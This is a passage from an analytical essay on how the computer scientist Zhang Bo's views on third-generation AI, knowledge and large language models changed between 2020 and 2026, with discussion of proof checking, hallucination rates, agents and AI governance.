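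In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus is similarly cautious about a newer hybrid that used almost a hundred times less energy than its rival. Its developers built it for one purpose, and he calls the approach a starting point.

Chinese researchers have also worked on adding knowledge to language models. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models*, list five ways to do it:

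- change the training objective, for example by hiding important names more often so that the model has to learn to fill them in;
- insert relevant parts of a knowledge graph into the input;
- turn such graphs into written exercises for further training;
- retrieve information while the model is answering;
- write the knowledge into the prompt.

All five feed existing knowledge to a neural network, and none turns raw features into symbols. The survey lists translating between logical rules and numbers as a continuing challenge.

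Other proposals came from a meeting of the China Computer Federation in July 2024. Wang Meng, Wang Zhongqing, Chen Lu and colleagues (2025), in *新一代知识工程*, report that Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, proposed a "knowledge forest" of organised expert knowledge that would be used with a large model for reasoning and let people trace answers to their sources. Chen Huajun of Zhejiang University argued that AI will always need symbols to serve people, and wanted language models to develop into "large knowledge models" that can handle many forms of knowledge. The participants agreed that joining symbols with language models was urgent, which was much the same goal Zhang's paper had set out four years earlier.

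### The proof checker

Early language models were poor at writing formal symbols. In 2023 Marcus and the computer scientist Doug Lenat published a test in which GPT-3 was asked to translate an English question into the logical language of Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. According to Scientific American, its translation looked convincing at first but treated a date as the thing touching a blue object.

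OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how much has changed. The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. According to Yang Liang's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), an OpenAI model found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day. The proof depended on a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

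A neural network produced the argument, and a symbolic system with human-readable rules checked it. This resembles the combination Zhang wanted, though the comparison is an interpretation that OpenAI did not make. The dates suggest that Lean confirmed the argument after the model found it, although proof checkers may also have been used in the model's training. The proof also fits Sutton's view, because Lean's logical rules contain nothing about waves and can check any amount of machine-generated mathematics.

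Mathematics is already written in symbols, so the proof did not require the triple-space model's hardest step, which is getting from sensory input, such as a camera image, to a concept, such as a wave. The proof therefore does not show that Zhang's three spaces would work for perception.

It also separates correctness from intelligibility, which Zhang expected to come together. Certification in Lean all but guarantees that a proof is correct, according to a Scientific American report on an earlier OpenAI result, but people may still struggle to understand the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses another OpenAI proof, which settled a question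 left open by his own work. He presumed that the proof was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, but found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

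## What Zhang has said about large language models since 2023

Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023) published an English version of their paper, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It does not seem to have been a response to ChatGPT. The abstract keeps the original thesis that neither symbols nor neural networks will be enough alone. The English version adds eleven references. Seven deal with attacks on neural networks or defences against them, none deals with language models, and the newest dates from 2021. One, a 2020 paper on attacks tailored to particular defences, supports the authors' pessimism about defences better than the news feature they had cited before.

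### ChatGPT as a step towards general AI

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, Zhang called ChatGPT a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle problems of any kind (Xu Jinghui 2023, *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革*, *Wenhui Daily*). His reasons were that its conversation resembled a person's and that it could do many tasks in any domain, whereas first- and second-generation systems had each done a single task in a limited domain. He called ChatGPT's ability to do many tasks across domains a major breakthrough. But he did not consider it AGI, because it had reached this level only in language.

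In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues left open whether a general method existed. They wrote that AI's founders began with general methods, such as trial and error or splitting a problem into parts, but could solve only toy problems like stacking blocks and noughts and crosses. Edward Feigenbaum and others then gave programs specialised knowledge, which made them useful but tied each one to its own subject. By 2023, Zhang thought neural networks had given researchers a general method, at least for language.

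He had also changed his mind about how knowledge affects the generality of AI. In 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that symbolic AI extends easily to new domains and tasks, although they also wrote in that paper that knowledge-driven systems solve only the problem they were built for. In 2023 he described both earlier generations of AI as confined to limited domains.

Zhang credited ChatGPT's abilities to three technologies: word embeddings, the transformer, and self-supervised learning by predicting the next word. This learning is called self-supervised because the correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

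The transformer is a network design built around a calculation called attention, which lets each word draw on the words around it. From the vector of the word it is processing, the network computes a "query" q. From every word j that it can draw on, it computes a "key" kⱼ and a "value" vⱼ. All of these are lists of numbers. The word's new vector is then

Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

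and d is the length of each key. Suppose the network is processing "bank" in "the river bank", and the scores q·kⱼ/√d are 2 for "river", 1 for "bank" itself and 0 for "the". The weights aⱼ come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "bank" draws mostly on "river". A transformer repeats this through many layers.

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, three years before the Tsinghua paper, which does not cite their work. Zhang and colleagues discussed word embeddings at length but considered them a lossy way of representing meaning. So they examined one of the three technologies but underestimated what it could do in combination with the others.

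Zhang also expected ChatGPT to change AI as a science. He said AI had never had a general theory because each system was built for its own domain, and that a method that worked across domains made such a theory possible. But even ChatGPT's developers could not explain where its abilities came from. Zhang called understanding how it works the "golden key" to further progress.

### The school song

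About a year before the conference, when ChatGPT was by his account still in the laboratory, Zhang had asked it for the words of Tsinghua's school song. It confidently made up the lyrics. Zhang typed in the correct ones, but ChatGPT got them wrong again when he asked later.

Reciting a song correctly is hard for a program that writes one word at a time. Even with a 99% chance of getting each word right, it would recite 100 words without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the song rarely appeared in its training text, the chance would be much lower, but its output would still sound like a school song.

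A simpler explanation for ChatGPT's failure to learn from the correction is that a conversation does not change a model's weights, so a correction helps only while it remains in the text the model is processing. HKU's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible output that either contradicts the facts or departs from the context. Xu does not say whether Zhang asked again in the same conversation or started a new one. If it was the same conversation, ChatGPT's answer did both. If it was a new one, ChatGPT had probably never received his correction.

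Zhang drew three complaints from his experience with ChatGPT:

- It easily makes things up, and he considered such errors inevitable.
- A different prompt can produce a completely different answer.
- It does not know when it is wrong, and its mistakes are hard to correct.

The complaint about prompts is a version of his older worry about robustness. The other two concern hallucination, and other researchers share his view that it cannot be eliminated. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said in January 2026 that hallucinations may never disappear completely, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). Yang cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove and is little help in predicting how often a model will get a fact wrong. Yang's comparison with risk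 and return in economics is more useful, because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but then it answers fewer questions.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models handle this trade-off. It calculates how often, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

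Each rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 18 false answers and a rate of 4% means about one. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

Zhang's complaint therefore still applies to some of the strongest models. But the 4% rate suggests that a large language model can usually avoid guessing when it lacks an answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models never detect their own errors. The figures do not show whether explicit knowledge contributed to that low rate.

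Zhang's remedy in 2023 was still third-generation AI. He said China should develop AI that is safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable, and that machine learning from big data must give correct results. The 2020 list had "extensible" instead of "controllable". Perhaps ChatGPT's range had made extensibility a less pressing goal, but one word in a newspaper report is weak evidence for this.

### Limited computing power

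In October 2024 Zhang gave an interview to CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, about how China could advance when computing power was constrained. The introduction to Du Junzhi's *How can China leverage its strengths in AI development?* describes Zhang's four elements (data, knowledge, computing power and algorithms) as the foundations of AI.

The 2020 paper suggests one answer, since a program that uses knowledge to learn from fewer examples should also need less computing power. But the language models that had impressed Zhang in 2023 owed much of their success to more data and computing power.

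China was still short of computing power in January 2026, when Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much. Lin said American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while most of the capacity on Lin's own side went to serving customers. Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing held by Tsinghua and the AI company Zhipu, at which Zhang gave the closing talk. ChinaTalk translated the remarks in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

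### Machines as subjects

Zhang told the summit that people were in a contradictory position. They want AI to take on ever more complex tasks, but they fear that it will surpass them and become a new "subject", a being with demands of its own. He distinguished three levels:

- **Functional subjects** act and get things done. Zhang thought AI had already reached this level, and he welcomed it.
- **Responsible subjects** can answer for what they do. He hoped AI would reach this level but thought it would be technically very difficult.
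- **Conscious subjects** have experiences. He said people fear this level most.

He added that company leaders may not need to think about something as distant as conscious machines. This advice is reasonable if the danger begins with consciousness, but a machine can do serious harm without being conscious. Lin made a similar point at the summit. According to Geopolitechs, Lin worried less about models saying something wrong than about their doing something wrong, and thought they needed the right values as well as abilities.

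Zhang wanted companies to think about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, but he questioned whether machines should align with humans at all. He said that humans are greedy and deceptive while machines originally had neither trait, so humans are clearly not the highest standard. This is a good objection to making machines imitate people, but a weaker one to making them do what people, on reflection, want. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of greed and deception, so they do not start out free of those traits.

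Zhang said the most important task in governance was to govern people, meaning researchers and users, rather than machines. He gave entrepreneurs much of the responsibility for governance, and he also wanted companies to make AI widely available, like water or electricity. Before large language models he had strongly opposed his students starting businesses, but he now thought the best of them should.

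Zhang acknowledged the fear that AI could surpass humans and asked how people should coexist with it. In ChinaTalk's translation, he did not go on to discuss how people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

### Talking and acting

On 20 September 2026, Zhang Bo told pupils at his old school that large language models can talk but cannot act. Zhang Liqing reported the remark, which Zhang Bo made while discussing world models and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot). Zhang Bo described two ways to add action. One combines language, vision and action, so that a system can respond to a camera image and an instruction with a movement. The other first learns a world model from video, which lets a system predict what will happen next, and then adds language and action. He also warned that investment would produce bubbles, and told the pupils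 not to build robots that only turn somersaults for show.

If he meant action in general, the remark was already out of date. A language model can act on a computer by writing a command, which ordinary software carries out. The software returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave such agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, seven weeks after Zhang's talk. Agents still fell short on most projects, but they could already do some professional work on a computer.

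The context suggests that Zhang meant physical action. This reading also fits his remark in January that AI had already become a functional subject, and his argument in 2020 that machines can learn some concepts only through experience. The index does not test physical action, since its projects are done on a computer.

### Development first

When a pupil asked how to balance governing AI with innovation, Zhang answered that China must put development first. He said the future world would be hard to govern unless China mastered AI, and that governing AI would be possible only with that mastery.

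This argument has some merit. A government without experts who can build advanced models will struggle to test them or to judge what companies tell it. A country that depends on foreign models also has less influence over international rules. But every other country can make the same argument, and if they all postpone governance until they have caught up, the leading country has a reason to speed up too.

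The argument also depends on what "mastering" AI means. Zhang said in 2023 that even ChatGPT's developers could not explain its abilities, so people can build a powerful model without understanding it. If governance requires understanding, putting development first could widen the gap between what models can do and what people know about them. If the most important task is to govern researchers and users, as he said in January, much of that work can begin before China has the best models.

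### The claims compared

| Subject | 2020 paper | July 2023 talk | 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Capture some meaning but lose much of it | One of three breakthroughs behind ChatGPT | No reported remark |
| Reach of deep learning | At a bottleneck; further progress uncertain | Many tasks in any domain; a step towards AGI | AI already a functional subject, but language models cannot act |
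| Elements of AI | Knowledge, data, algorithms, computing power | The same four | The same four |
| Main faults | Opaque and easily fooled | Makes things up, depends on the prompt, cannot tell when it is wrong | Second-generation AI is "black-box learning" |
| Third-generation AI | Robust and interpretable | Safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable | Combines knowledge and data to reach real understanding |

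Zhang came to think much more highly of neural networks without changing his list of elements. He could keep the list because he now found knowledge inside the language models.

### What counts as knowledge

In 2023 Zhang said that the three technologies had changed how machines process text, so that they treated it as knowledge rather than data. According to Xu, Zhang concluded from this that reaching AGI required adding knowledge to data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang Liqing's report of the 2026 school talk likewise describes large models as a combination of knowledge and data, though this is the reporter's paraphrase.

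Zhang had judged similar systems differently in 2020. The translation programs in the paper also learned from text, but he and his colleagues still wanted to add linguistic knowledge to them, evidently because they did not think training on text had supplied enough.

A more charitable reading is that Zhang had always regarded text as recorded human knowledge. The 2020 paper says that human knowledge usually takes the form of natural language, which is hard for computers to process. Its diagram of the dual-space model includes text as a source from which a machine could acquire knowledge automatically. On this reading, Zhang meant the same thing by "knowledge" throughout but changed his mind about how well machines could use it. That would be a sensible revision, since language models recover far more meaning from text than the older programs did.

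But text also records mistakes, lies and fiction, and next-word prediction rewards a model for predicting a false sentence as much as a true one. More importantly, although people can read the training text, they cannot simply look up a fact in a model's weights, check it and correct it. Zhang had wanted explicit knowledge largely because it would make AI understandable and reliable, and much of that benefit is lost when the knowledge is stored in weights.

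This creates a problem for his theory. If what a model learns from text counts as knowledge, then large language models already have all four elements and should be robust and interpretable, but by Zhang's own account ChatGPT was neither. If it does not count, then ChatGPT's success is no evidence that AI needs a fourth element. Zhang could reply that the elements have to be combined in the right way. He does not appear to have called language models third-generation AI, which he still described in 2023 as something China had to develop. To make that reply, however, he would need to explain what the right combination is and how to recognise the "real understanding" it should produce.

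Deng Zhonghan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who leads a chip project, uses "knowledge" in the older sense. In an interview with the reporter Zhang Shoulin (2026), *中国工程院院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉*, he proposed adding human rules and constraints to a language model's calculations. Graphics processors would predict the next word fragment, while an ordinary processor would handle logic, cause and effect, and physical limits, and block predictions that broke the rules. This is much closer to the 2020 proposal than training on more text would be. But Deng was promoting his own chips and gave no figure for how much the method reduces hallucination.
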